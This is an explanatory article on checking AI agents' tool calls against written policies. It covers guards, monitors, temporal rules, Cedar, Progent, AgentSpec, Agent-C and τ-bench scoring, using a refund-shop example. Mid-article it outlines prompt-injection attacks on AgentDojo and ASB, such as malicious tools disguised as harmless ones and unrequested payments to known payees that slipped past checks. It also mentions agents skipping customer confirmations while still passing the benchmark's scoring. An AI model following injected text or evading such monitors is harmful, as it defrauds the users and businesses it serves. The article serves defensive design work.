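# Behavioural policies and tool-call assertions for AI agents

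## What a tool call is and what it means to check one

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions as well as generate text. It acts through tools, which are functions a developer has made available to the model, such as a database query, a refund or a shell command. A tool call is the model's request to run one of these functions with particular arguments. Many tool calls only read information. Others, called state-changing calls, alter something outside the agent, such as a booking, a payment or a file, and a wrong one can be hard to undo.

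Organisations that deploy customer-facing agents usually write a policy in ordinary prose that sets out what the agent may, must and must not do. The model receives this policy as part of its instructions and usually follows it, but not always, so developers also restate clauses of the policy as rules that a program can evaluate, and run those rules against what the agent does. A predicate is a condition inside such a rule that is true or false of a given tool call. An assertion is a predicate that must hold, and its failure counts as a test failure or a violation.

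### The agent loop

A language model can describe a refund, but it needs other software to issue one. *How tool use works*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes this arrangement as a contract in which the developer specifies the operations and the shape of their inputs, the model chooses which to call and when, and other software runs them.

1. The application sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments.
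2. The model replies with text for the user, or with one or more tool calls. A call consists of a tool's name and a set of arguments in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data.
3. The application reads the call out of the reply and runs the matching function.
4. The application adds the function's result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.
5. The model either makes another call, which returns the loop to step 3, or finishes.

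OpenAI's *Function calling*, the equivalent guide for GPT models, describes the same flow. One of its sample tools issues refunds for lost orders.

Between steps 2 and 3, the call exists as data in the developer's program but has not yet run. This is when a guard, a component outside the model, decides whether the call may run. But Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers. The application usually learns of those calls after they have finished, when a check in the developer's code can no longer stop them.

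The ordered record of one run, with its messages, calls, results and final state, is the trajectory.

### A refund agent with six clauses

Take an online shop whose agent handles refunds. It has two tools. `lookup_order` returns what the customer bought, what they paid and how they paid it. `issue_refund(order, amount, account)` sends money. The shop's policy has six clauses:

- (a) Refund no more than the customer paid.
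- (b) Refund only to the original payment method.
- (c) Refund only after looking up the order.
- (d) Refund at most $500 per customer per day.
- (e) Refund only after the customer confirms.
- (f) Make a goodwill payment only for serious inconvenience.

Suppose a customer paid $80 for a lamp, by card, and the model produces this call:

```json
{"name": "issue_refund",
 "arguments": {"order": "A-1042", "amount": 120.00, "account": "card-4417"}}
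```

The tool exists, all three arguments are present, and the amount is a number. The call is well-formed. It also breaks clause (a).

Model providers have largely automated the first kind of correctness. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a mode that restricts the model, as it generates text, to output that fits the tool's schema. Without this mode, a model calling a booking tool that expects a whole number of passengers might supply the word "two" instead of the number 2. The mode guarantees names, types and required fields, but not the size of a number. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the enforced schemas cannot include a minimum or maximum for a number, and most of the company's software libraries move such a limit into the field's description, where the model can read it. Some of the libraries then compare the reply with the original limit in the developer's own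 code, which is a small check of the second kind.

A richer schema language would not rescue clause (a) anyway, because the right maximum differs from one order to the next. None of the six clauses concerns the arguments alone. Each needs some fact from outside the call:

| Clause | What a check has to know |
|---|---|
| (a) Amount | The price paid, from the order record |
| (b) Account | The payment method on the order record |
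| (c) Lookup first | The earlier calls in this run |
| (d) Daily limit | All of today's refunds to this customer, including those from other conversations |
| (e) Confirmation | What the customer wrote, and which refund they were agreeing to |
| (f) Goodwill | Whether the inconvenience was serious, which is a judgement |

A developer can sometimes design a tool so that a clause needs no check. OpenAI advises against making the model fill in arguments that the program already knows. If `issue_refund` had no `account` argument and took the payment method from the order record, no call could break clause (b). The shop's tool does have that argument, so clause (b) needs a check.

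### Contracts and monitors

The vocabulary for conditions like these comes from design by contract, which Bertrand Meyer developed in the 1980s around his programming language Eiffel. In *Applying “Design by Contract”*, Meyer presented it as a way to make software more reliable, meaning both correct and robust. Every routine has a contract with its callers. A precondition must be true when the call arrives. A postcondition is what the routine guarantees on return, and Eiffel Software, which maintains the language, notes in its tutorial that the guarantee covers only calls that met the precondition. An invariant holds both before and after each call. For `issue_refund`, "the amount is at most the price paid" is a precondition, and "the total refunded has risen by exactly this amount" is a postcondition. "The total refunded on an order never exceeds the price paid" is an invariant. It is needed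 as well as the precondition because two refunds of $80 on the $80 lamp each satisfy the precondition, but the second breaks the invariant.

Design by contract makes the caller responsible for meeting the precondition. A caller without bugs never violates it, so programmers often turn the checks off in the released version. When the caller is a language model, the check has to stay on in deployment, because nobody can inspect the model and establish that it will never issue a call for $120 on an $80 order.

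In runtime verification, a field whose name dates from a 2001 workshop, a monitor reads a trace, the sequence of events e1, e2, …, en from one execution, and checks whether it satisfies a specification. Leucker and Schallhart, in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, compare this with testing and with model checking (which explores all the behaviours of a formal model of the system), and mention contract enforcement as one use. A standard example is the rule that a Java program stepping through a list must call `hasNext()`, and get the answer true, before it calls `next()`. Clause (c) has the same form, with `lookup_order` in place of `hasNext()`. An online monitor runs alongside the program and can intervene, while an offline monitor reads a stored trace afterwards. Both can check only executions that took place, so a clean record does not prove anything about future conversations.

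### One predicate, three places to run it

Here is clause (a) as a predicate, written in Python, though dedicated policy languages exist too:

```python
def within_price_paid(args, orders):
    paid = orders[args["order"]]["paid"]
    return 0 < args["amount"] <= paid
```

(The lower bound is there because a negative refund would be a charge.)

Before release, a developer can run the agent against a simulated customer and a copy of the database, then apply this function to every `issue_refund` call in the trajectory. The test fails if the function returns `False` for any of them. In deployment, a guard can evaluate the same function before each call runs. If it returns `False`, the guard blocks the refund and the model receives an error message instead of a result, so it can correct the amount or explain the problem to the customer. An auditor can also apply the function to last month's logs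 and list the refunds that broke the clause, but those refunds have already been paid.

The function is the same in a test, a guard and an audit, but `orders` differs. In a test, it is a table that the developer made up and controls. In a guard, it should be the shop's live order system, which counts as trusted evidence because the price comes from a reliable record and not from the agent's statement that the lamp cost $120. In an audit, it needs to be the record as it stood at the moment of the call. If the log contains only the order number, the auditor has to use today's record, which someone may have edited since.

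A guard can check only what has happened so far, whereas a test or an audit can check the complete trajectory. "Every refund must lead to a confirmation email" is easy to evaluate on a finished run but impossible to evaluate at the moment of the refund. The consequences of a wrong verdict also differ considerably. A false alarm in an audit wastes some of a reviewer's time, while the same false alarm in a guard denies a customer a refund that the shop owes them.

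A correct predicate can still fail if the guard applies it incorrectly. A model's reply can contain several calls, and OpenAI recommends that developers assume it will. If a reply contains two $300 refunds to the same customer, and the guard checks each against today's total before either has run, both fit under clause (d)'s $500 limit and the customer receives $600.

### How τ-bench and τ²-bench work

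Researchers who study agents under a written policy often use τ-bench or its successor. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) puts an agent at the service desk of a fictional shop and a fictional airline. The shop has a database of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, seven tools that write to it, and 115 tasks. The airline has 50 tasks and more intricate rules, such as baggage allowances that vary by cabin and membership tier. The agent's prompt contains the policy. Only the agent can look into the database, and only through its tools.

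A second language model plays the customer, following a private instruction. In one task it plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop will do only the return or only the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. When the conversation ends, a program compares the final database with a goal state, in which the only change for this task is the return of the bottle. The program also searches the agent's messages for the required facts, "54.04" and "41.64". The run scores 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise.

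This scoring is quick and needs no human judge, but it works only if the policy and the customer's wishes together allow exactly one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues put much of their effort into meeting this condition, running each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checking the tasks with low success rates for ambiguous instructions.

The retail policy is much like the refund shop's. A refund must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card, and the agent must list the details of an action and obtain an explicit yes before it changes anything. The tools enforce some of these rules, and the agent is responsible for the rest. The exchange tool's code rejects an order that has not arrived, an item that isn't in the order, and a gift card with too little money on it. It does not check for the customer's agreement, a requirement that appears only in the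 tool's description and the policy document. The benchmark's creators warn the agent in the airline policy that the tool will not check the cancellation rules.

The final database also can't show whether the agent followed some clauses. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a run can score 1 even if the agent issued a return without asking the customer. In the refund shop, comparison with a goal state would catch a wrong amount or a wrong account, which violate clauses (a) and (b). It would miss violations of clause (c), because looking up an order doesn't change the database, and of clause (e), because the confirmation is in the conversation. There is also some evidence that the retail tasks depend more on common sense than on the policy. When the researchers deleted the policy from their strongest agent's prompt, its success rate fell by 4.4 percentage points in retail, compared with 22.4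 in the airline domain. A good retail score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an agent follows the rules well.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain where the customer also has tools. The simulated customer has a mock phone, with 15 tools that read its state and 15 that change it, and the agent has to talk the customer through the repair. The researchers build the tasks from small parts. Each part has functions that introduce a fault (such as switching on airplane mode), tool calls that fix it, and assertion functions that test the final state (such as whether the phone's service is connected). A program confirms that the full set of fixes satisfies every assertion and that the task stays unsolved until the last fix. Combining the parts yields 2,285 tasks, and the benchmark uses a balanced sample of 114.

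τ²-bench also widens what a task can count as success. Besides the database comparison and the search for required facts, a task may use assertion functions on the final state, a statement in plain language about the conversation, or a match against the expected tool calls. The telecom tasks use assertion functions alone, so any route to a working phone will do.

An agent can fail a run because the simulated customer made a mistake. Human annotators read samples of 50 to 100 conversations per domain and found mistakes by the simulated customer in 47% of the airline conversations, 40% of the retail ones and 16% of the telecom ones. Most were harmless, but mistakes made the task impossible to complete in 13% of airline conversations, 12% of retail ones and 6% of telecom ones. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower telecom figures to the phone's tools, which leave the simulated customer less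 room to improvise.

### Measuring consistency with pass^k

A shop that handles the same request thousands of times cares less about whether its agent can get it right than about whether it gets it right every time. For this Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds at a task in all of k independent attempts, averaged over tasks. To estimate it, run each task n times, with n at least k, and count the successes c:

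pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the ratio is the share of all possible groups of k trials in which every trial succeeded. For a task with 6 successes in 8 trials, pass^1 = 6/8 = 0.75 and pass^4 = C(6, 4) / C(8, 4) = 15/70 = 0.21. Raising 0.75 to the fourth power gives 0.32. That method overestimates pass^4 on average, while the ratio is unbiased.

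The similar-looking pass@k, common in research on code generation, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the same task, pass@4 is 1, because with only two failures any four trials include a success. This measure suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep the one that works, but it doesn't suit refunds, because a customer whose refund went to the wrong card can't choose a different attempt.

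Two agents with the same average success rate can differ widely on pass^k. An agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 trials on each of two tasks has a pass^1 of 0.75 and a pass^4 of 0.21. An agent that succeeds in all 8 trials on the first task and 4 of 8 on the second also has a pass^1 of 0.75, but its pass^4 is 0.51 because all its failures are on one task. An agent that skips the customer's confirmation on every run can still have a perfect pass^k if the scoring doesn't check for confirmation.

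In Yao and colleagues' 2024 tests, the best agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, solved 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks on a single attempt. Its retail pass^8, the chance of solving the same task in all of eight attempts, was below 25%. These figures are now mainly of historical interest.

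## Rules about a single tool call

The simplest rules judge a tool call by its name, its arguments and the records that those arguments point to. Each rule names the tool it covers, sets a condition on the arguments, gives an effect (allow or forbid) and specifies a response, such as an error message for the model. Here are clauses (a) and (b) of the refund policy as forbid rules, in an informal notation:

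```
forbid issue_refund
  when  amount <= 0 or amount > price_paid(order)
  reply "Refund more than zero and no more than the customer paid."

forbid issue_refund
  when  account != payment_method(order)
  reply "Refund only to the original payment method."
```

`price_paid` and `payment_method` read the order record, so the model can't influence them except by choosing the order number. The customer with order A-1042 paid $80 for the lamp with card-4417. Two possible refunds come out like this:

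| Test | $80 to card-4417 | $120 to card-4417 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the amount zero or less? | No | No |
| Is the amount more than $80? | No | Yes |
| Is the account anything other than card-4417? | No | No |
| Outcome | No rule matches | The amount rule matches |

The guard refuses the $120 refund and sends the model the amount rule's message. One broken rule is enough for a refusal, even though the account is correct. No rule forbids or allows the $80 refund, so whether it runs depends on how the guard handles calls that match no rule.

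### Default-allow and default-deny

A default-allow guard runs any call that no rule forbids, while a default-deny guard refuses any call that no rule allows. If the shop adds an `issue_store_credit` tool without writing a rule for it, a default-allow guard lets the agent hand out credit without limit, and the shop may not find out until it does its accounts. A default-deny guard stops the agent from using the tool at all. This is over-blocking, the refusal of calls that the policy permits. It is a nuisance, but it is easier to notice than missing money because somebody will probably complain within the day.

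Default-deny needs allow rules, and these combine in a way that can catch a developer out. Suppose the developer turns the two clauses into two allow rules, one for refunds up to the price paid and one for refunds to the original payment method. The $120 refund to card-4417 now runs, because it satisfies the account rule and a single allow rule is enough. Adding an allow rule can only widen what the agent may do, so limits that must hold together have to share one condition:

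```
allow issue_refund
  when  amount > 0 and amount <= price_paid(order)
        and account == payment_method(order)
```

Adding a forbid rule can only narrow what the agent may do. A developer can therefore also write one broad allow rule and a separate forbid rule for each limit, as long as the guard has a fixed way to resolve calls that match both kinds of rule.

### How Cedar resolves conflicts

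Cedar is an open-source authorisation language from Amazon Web Services. An application sends Cedar a request with a principal (who is acting), an action, a resource and a context holding other details. Cedar evaluates its policies against the request and returns allow or deny. For the refund shop, the agent is the principal, the tool is the action, the order is the resource, and the amount and account go in the context. Amounts are in cents because Cedar's ordinary numbers are integers.

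```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund-desk",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
) when {
  context.amount > 0 && context.amount <= resource.paid
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
) unless {
  context.account == resource.payment_method
};
```

Cedar allows a request if at least one permit policy matches and no forbid policy does. Three refunds on the lamp show how this works:

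- $80 to card-4417 matches the permit policy and not the forbid policy, so Cedar allows it.
- $120 to card-4417 matches neither policy, so Cedar denies it by default.
- $80 to card-9920 matches both, and Cedar denies it because a forbid always overrides a permit.

The order of the policies makes no difference, and they have no priorities. Someone who reads the forbid policy can rely on it without reading the others. However, this makes exceptions awkward. If the shop wants managers to be able to approve a refund to a different card, adding a permit policy will not work, so someone has to write the exception into the forbid policy.

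If a policy reads an attribute that the order record lacks, Cedar skips that policy and decides using the rest. Skipping a permit policy is safe because it leaves less for the agent to do, but skipping a forbid policy can let through an action that should be blocked. In the example above, an order with no `payment_method` would cause an error in the forbid policy, and Cedar would then allow an $80 refund to any card. Cedar's validator, which checks policies against a declared data schema before they are used, is meant to catch this by rejecting any policy that reads an optional attribute without first testing that it exists. A developer can also move the account condition into the permit policy, where a missing attribute leads to a refusal.

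### Progent's rule language

Cedar is a general language for access control, and a developer has to map tool calls onto it. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, designed a language for tool calls specifically. Their aim is least privilege, meaning that an agent should be able to make only the calls its current task needs. In the language as they first published it, a rule has this form:

```
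effect tool when { conditions } fallback response priority n
```

The effect is `allow` or `forbid`. The conditions are expressions over the tool's arguments, and all of them must hold for the rule to match. They can compare values, test whether a value is in a list, match text against a pattern, measure the length of an array, and use `and`, `or` and `not`. If Progent refuses the call, the fallback can end the run, ask the user what to do, or return a message to the model. By default, it returns a message that explains the refusal and asks the model to try other tools or arguments and carry on with the user's task.

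When the model proposes a call, Progent collects the rules for that tool and sorts them by priority, putting forbid rules before allow rules of equal priority. The first rule whose conditions hold determines whether the call is allowed. If no rule's conditions hold, Progent blocks the call. Progent and Cedar both deny by default, but in Progent a higher-priority allow rule can override a forbid rule. This makes exceptions easy to add, but nobody can be sure a prohibition holds without reading the rules ranked above it.

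Progent's conditions compare arguments with each other or with fixed values, so the grammar has no equivalent of `price_paid(order)`. A rule for the lamp has to contain the actual figures:

```
allow issue_refund
  when { order == "A-1042", 0 < amount, amount <= 80,
         account == "card-4417" }
```

Other code has to write this rule once `lookup_order` returns the price and the card. Progent supports such updates during a run. Shi and colleagues give the example of a banking assistant that has to pay Apple but doesn't yet know the account number. After a trusted `get_recipient` tool returns the number, an update restricts `send_money` to that account.

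### Checking the rules themselves

Software can find some mistakes in a rule before it goes live. Progent's type checker reports errors such as a condition that refers to the third element of an argument that isn't an array. Progent also has an overlap analyser, which checks each pair of rules about the same tool to see whether any arguments could match both. It does this with Z3, a solver that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. If one rule allows refunds up to $80 and another forbids refunds above $50, a $60 refund matches both, so the analyser warns the developer. It doesn't change the rules, because the overlap may be intentional.

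The opposite mistake is to leave a gap between rules. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduces a verifier for CEL, a small language for writing conditions. In its example, an engineer assumes that every network request uses either a port up to 80 or a port above 1024. The verifier tests this assumption against all integers and returns a counterexample, port 81. A refund policy would have the same fault if it let the agent handle refunds under $100 and a manager handle those over $100, because nobody could handle a refund of exactly $100.

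AWS offers an analysis tool for Cedar that compares two sets of policies and reports, for instance, that they allow exactly the same requests or that the new set is more permissive. Someone who has tidied up a refund rule could use it to check whether the new version allows any extra requests. A solver can only compare rules with other rules or with a stated property. It can prove that no policy allows a refund above `resource.paid`, but it can't establish that the shop's managers meant `paid` to include the delivery charge.

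### Progent on AgentDojo

Shi and colleagues tested Progent mainly against prompt injection, an attack in which someone places text in content the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, to make it follow their instructions instead of the user's. The AgentDojo benchmark contains such attacks on four assistants, which handle banking, Slack messages, travel bookings, and office email and calendars. Progent combined generic rules, written by hand, with task-specific rules that a language model wrote from the user's request and revised during the run. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agents completed about as many of their users' tasks as before. (The paper's first version reported a fall from 41.2% to 2.2%.)

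The 1.0% comes from a setting in which Progent accepted every revision automatically, to imitate a careless user. More attacks succeeded when the researchers turned revisions off and kept the model's initial rules for the whole run. In the paper's first version, the initial rules alone brought the rate down to 3.8%. When a security-conscious person reviewed the initial rules and every revision that widened the agent's permissions, no attacks succeeded. That person would have had fairly little to read during a run, because a solver classified each revision as narrowing or widening permissions, and only 6% widened them.

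On another benchmark, ASB, the attacker can also add a malicious tool to the agent's toolset. Model-written rules alone cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. In most of the attacks that still succeeded, the malicious tool's name and description were much like a harmless tool's. Hand-written rules cut the rate to zero, which isn't surprising, because their author knew which tools to trust.

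These experiments are of limited use to the refund shop because Shi and colleagues assume that the user is honest and that only the content the agent reads may be hostile. This is reasonable for a personal assistant, whose user has the authority to decide what it should do, but wrong for a service desk. If a customer asks for $120 back on an $80 lamp, rules derived from the customer's request could well allow it, so the shop has to base its rules on its own policy.

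The researchers also left out two travel attacks that try to make the agent choose a different but legitimate hotel. Booking a hotel is part of the user's task, so a rule that permits the task also permits the attack. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, both as the agent and to write the rules.

### AgentSpec's triggers, checks and responses

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, took a different approach, in which a rule describes a dangerous situation and what to do about it. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. The trigger is an event, such as a proposed action, a change in the agent's surroundings or the end of the task. The check is a list of predicates, and the rule applies only if all of them are true. Clause (a) could look like this, using the `within_price_paid` predicate from the refund shop:

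```
rule @refund_amount
trigger
  issue_refund
check
  !within_price_paid
enforce
  llm_self_examine
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". An assertion states what must be true of a call, but an AgentSpec check describes a violation, so a developer has to negate an assertion to reuse it as a check. The predicates are ordinary Python functions that can look up the order record, so the rule works for every order without an update.

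AgentSpec has no allow rules. An action that triggers nothing goes ahead, so the system is default-allow, and a conflict between permission and prohibition cannot arise. It offers four responses to a match:

| Response | What happens | In the refund shop |
|---|---|---|
| `user_inspection` | A person approves or rejects the action | A member of staff looks at the refund |
| `llm_self_examine` | The model learns which rule it broke and plans a corrective action | The agent offers $80 instead |
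| `invoke_action` | The system runs an action that the developer chose in advance | A ticket goes to a manager |
| `stop` | The run ends | The customer has to start again |

Who should confirm an action under `user_inspection` depends on whose interests the rule protects. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user wants to send $100 to Bob. The rule requires confirmation unless the recipient is a verified family member, in case the agent has picked the wrong Bob. The user would lose the money, so it makes sense to ask the user. In the refund shop, the customer would benefit from a $120 refund, so asking the customer to confirm it would not protect the shop.

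### Three experiments with AgentSpec

Wang and colleagues first tried hand-written rules on an agent that writes and runs Python code. They used 750 risky instructions, 30 for each of 25 kinds of risk, and wrote rules for each kind from the dataset's description of it. Across all 25 kinds, the agent tried to run code 422 times and the rules flagged 333 of those attempts, or 79%. The paper's headline figure is over 90%, which fits the counts if one leaves out two kinds of bug that the agent's code turned out not to contain. Detection was very uneven. The rules caught every attempt to post sensitive files online but only 3 of 25 programs in the side-channel category, which covers indirect leaks of information, for example through a program's timing.

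The researchers then inspected the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, so about one in six of the interruptions would have been unnecessary. The 58 included all 24 programs in the category for unsafe deserialisation, which means rebuilding data from a stored form that could contain hidden commands. Those 24 programs only rebuilt a fixed, harmless object.

In AgentSpec's household-robot experiment, the robot without rules carried out between 0% and 79% of the dangerous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. With 12 rules it carried out none. Its success on safe instructions fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, a modest amount of over-blocking. One rule prevented 96 of the 250 dangerous scenarios. It lets the robot pour liquid only onto objects listed as safe to get wet, such as a houseplant, which prevents it from pouring liquid onto a laptop. AgentSpec as a whole is default-allow,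 but this rule applies default-deny to one argument of one action.

The driving experiment used Apollo, an autonomous driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, and eight scenarios in which the car had broken a traffic law, hit something or failed to finish its journey. With rules from earlier research, the car complied in all eight. This is a small sample, and the rules already existed for those scenarios. Evaluating the predicates took under 3 milliseconds on average across the code and robot experiments, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for a whole run.

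Wang and colleagues also asked o1, then OpenAI's strongest reasoning model, to write the rules. For the code agent, o1's rules caught 87.26% of the risky programs. Some of the misses occurred because the rules were too close to the examples in the prompt. For instance, a rule to protect system configuration files might cover only the files named in an example. These results are from early 2025, and current models may do better.

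For the robots, the paper reports a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. Precision normally means the share of flagged cases that are unsafe, and recall means the share of unsafe cases that the rules flag. But the paper also describes the 95.56% as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, which would make it the recall. The two descriptions can't both be correct, so it is unclear whether the rules missed about 4% of the unsafe cases or about 29%. The individual errors are easier to interpret. One rule wrongly allowed a kettle full of wine on the stove. Another, meant to prevent dangerous spills, banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant.

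In the driving tests, o1's rules prevented the violation in 5 of the 8 scenarios. Two of the three failures involved traffic lights, and the third involved a speed limit for fog and rain, which o1 had applied only to the fast lane. Even a successful rule could be crude. The hand-written collision rule adjusts the car's following and overtaking distances when the vehicle ahead is within 10 metres, while o1's version stops the car suddenly whenever an obstacle is within 5 metres.

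### What a single-call rule misses

Progent's implementation stores its rules as JSON Schema, the format that developers already use to describe tool arguments. Even a strict schema may not enforce clause (b), which requires the refund to go to the card that paid for this order. A schema for `account` can require the word "card", a hyphen and four digits, but card-9920 meets that requirement and belongs to a stranger. Restricting the argument to cards in the shop's database doesn't help, because the stranger may be a customer too. Even a list of this customer's own cards is too broad, because it may include cards that weren't used for this order.

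*NOMOS*, a system that compiles written policies into checks on tool calls, had a similar problem on AgentDojo. *NOMOS* (2026) reports that in the banking tasks, none of the attacks that the benchmark counted as successful got a malicious state-changing call past the checks. However, injected instructions still led to payments that the user hadn't asked for, sent to the valid accounts of known payees. In one travel task, the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address that the user had named in the request. The recipient was acceptable, but the email shouldn't have included those numbers, and the written policy had no clause about the contents.

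How well a rule works also depends on how much the arguments show about what the call will do. The robot's `pour` action takes a target object, which a predicate can look up in a list. The code agent's tool takes an entire program, so a predicate has to determine from the text what the program will do. Wang and colleagues suggest that a check for file deletion could search for a command such as `os.system("rm")`, but Python has several other ways to delete a file. They acknowledge that tracing how data moves through the program would make such checks more accurate.

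Conditions on a call's arguments, however precise, don't account for earlier calls, so a second $80 refund on the lamp passes the same rules as the first. A lower limit doesn't solve this, because an agent that needs approval for refunds above $50 can still send $40 twice. To catch either case, the guard needs a record of the refunds the shop has already paid.

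## Rules that depend on what happened earlier

Suppose the agent's first call in a conversation is an $80 refund on the lamp, to card-4417. The amount and the account are correct, but the agent hasn't looked up the order, so the call breaks clause (c). The same call after `lookup_order` complies. Clause (d) covers a longer period, so a $200 refund that is allowed in the morning is forbidden in the afternoon if the customer has received $400 in between.

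A guard that reads the order record will refuse a wrong amount whether or not the agent looked first. Clause (c) is still useful because the record may also contain things that no rule mentions, such as a note that the shop has already sent a replacement lamp, and an agent that skips the lookup can't take them into account. Rabinovich, Boaz and Zwerdling (2026), in *Near-Miss*, found insufficiently informed decisions in 8–17% of the runs with state-changing calls on τ²-bench's airline tasks, even where the final database was correct.

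### Once, previously and since

Temporal logic adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Three of them refer only to events so far, so a guard can evaluate them when a call is made. In the definitions, the events of a trajectory are numbered from 1, and φ and ψ stand for any conditions on an event.

| Operator | True at event i if | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| once φ | φ is true at event i or at some earlier event | ∃ j ≤ i: φ(j) |
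| previously φ | event i has a predecessor, and φ is true there | i > 1 and φ(i − 1) |
| φ since ψ | ψ is true at some event up to i, and φ is true at every event after that one, up to and including i | ∃ j ≤ i: ψ(j) and ∀ k (j < k ≤ i → φ(k)) |

Here is a run with five events:

1. The agent looks up order A-1042.
2. The customer confirms the $80 refund.
3. The agent looks up the order again.
4. The agent issues the refund.
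5. The agent issues the same refund again.

| Condition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| once lookup | true | true | true | true | true |
| once confirm | false | true | true | true | true |
| previously confirm | false | false | true | false | false |
| (not refund) since confirm | false | true | true | false | false |

Clause (c) becomes `refund → once lookup`, where the arrow means "only if". Both refunds satisfy it. Clause (e), which requires the customer's confirmation, is harder to write. With `once confirm`, one "yes" would authorise any number of refunds. With `previously confirm`, the guard would refuse even the first refund, because the second lookup came between the confirmation and the payment. The developer wants to know whether a refund has already used up the confirmation:

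```
refund → previously ((not refund) since confirm)
```

At event 4, the guard uses the value of the last row at event 3, which is true, so the refund runs. At event 5, it uses the value at event 4, which is false, so it refuses.

"φ since ψ" is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and "φ since ψ" was true at the previous event. The guard can therefore store one bit for each operator instead of rereading the whole trajectory. In practice it needs a separate bit for each order, because looking up one order shouldn't authorise a refund on another.

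### Running totals

These operators can express whether something happened, but clause (d) depends on how much. Suppose a customer asks for three $200 refunds on the same day, each on a different order, and the shop's developer has written the clause as a $500 limit on a single call.

| Refund | Already paid today | Total if it runs | Limit of $500 per call | Clause (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $0 | $200 | Pass | Pass |
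| $200 | $200 | $400 | Pass | Pass |
| $200 | $400 | $600 | Pass | Fail |

The correct condition is `paid_today(customer) + amount <= 500`. The third refund fails this condition, and the error message sent to the model can include the $100 that remains.

The total has to come from the shop's payment records, because the trajectory doesn't include refunds from the customer's other conversations. To handle refunds that run at the same time, the guard can add each amount to the total before the payment runs and subtract it again if the payment fails. "Per day" also needs a definition. If the total resets at midnight, a customer can receive $500 at 23:55 and another $500 ten minutes later. A rolling 24-hour window would prevent this.

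### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

Once a run has broken clause (c) or (d), nothing later can undo the violation. Computer scientists call such a policy a safety property, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. "Every refund must lead to a confirmation email" is a liveness property, which requires something good to happen eventually. The email could still arrive no matter how long the customer has waited, so there is no point in the run at which the policy has definitely been broken.

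Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) examined what a monitor can enforce if it watches a run step by step and can only respond by stopping it. Because the monitor decides from the steps so far, stopping one run means rejecting every run that begins the same way, including any that would have gone on to satisfy the policy. Schneider concluded that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. It can't enforce the email rule, because stopping an agent that has paid the refund but not yet sent the email guarantees that the email never goes out.

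A monitor can enforce a safety property only if it can prevent the bad event. "Send the email within ten minutes" is a safety property, because a run that misses the deadline has failed for good, but a monitor can't keep the ten minutes from passing. A developer can often replace such a rule with one about the next call, such as "Issue no further refund until the email for the last one has gone out", which is easy to enforce.

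In *Edit Automata* (2005), Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker studied monitors that can also suppress and insert actions, and showed that these can enforce some policies that aren't safety properties. For example, a monitor could hold back the refund until the agent proposes the email, then release both. If the agent never proposes the email, the refund is never issued and the rule still holds. The monitor could also send the email itself, as AgentSpec can with `invoke_action`. Holding back a call works only if the agent can continue without the result, so it wouldn't work for `lookup_order`, whose result the model needs to decide what to do next.

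### Agent-C's language

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe Agent-C, a system that combines rules about the order of calls with facts from the tools' own records. Its language has five basic predicates, where P and Q are tools:

| Predicate | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `Before(P, Q)` | Every call to P has an earlier call to Q |
| `After(P, Q)` | Every call to P has a later call to Q |
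| `Seq(P, Q)` | The run contains a call to P and, later, a call to Q |
| `Forall(P)` | Every call to P meets a condition |
| `Exists(P)` | At least one call to P meets a condition |

The full forms also take conditions on the calls. These can compare arguments, read a tool's records with `state(...)`, or refer to the result of an earlier call with `output(...)`. Clause (c) could look like this:

```
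before(
  issue_refund(order=o), True,
  f:lookup_order(order=p),
  o == p && output(f) != "not found"
)
```

`True` means the rule applies to every refund. The last line requires that the lookup was for the same order and found it. Like `once`, `Before` tests only whether a suitable earlier event exists, regardless of what has happened since.

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record of the run and checks whether any continuation could satisfy all the rules. It does this with Z3, the solver that Progent uses to find overlapping rules. Agent-C rejects a refund that has no earlier lookup, because no continuation can supply one. If an `After` rule requires the confirmation email, Agent-C allows the refund because the email could still follow. If the model then tries to finish without sending the email, Agent-C ends the run in an error state. It doesn't send the missing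 email itself, so Schneider's limit still applies.

### Checking a call while the model writes it

Most guards wait for a complete call and then accept or refuse it. If the developer runs the model on their own hardware, Agent-C can intervene while the model is still generating the call:

1. The model generates the name of a tool.
2. It generates the arguments one at a time. Agent-C checks each argument's type and discards only the faulty one.
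3. When the call is complete, Agent-C reads the facts it needs from the tools' records and runs the solver.
4. If the call breaks a rule, Agent-C deletes the text back to the tool's name, and the model tries again with a penalty on repeating the rejected call.
5. After a fixed number of failures, Agent-C records an error message that the model can read on its next turn.

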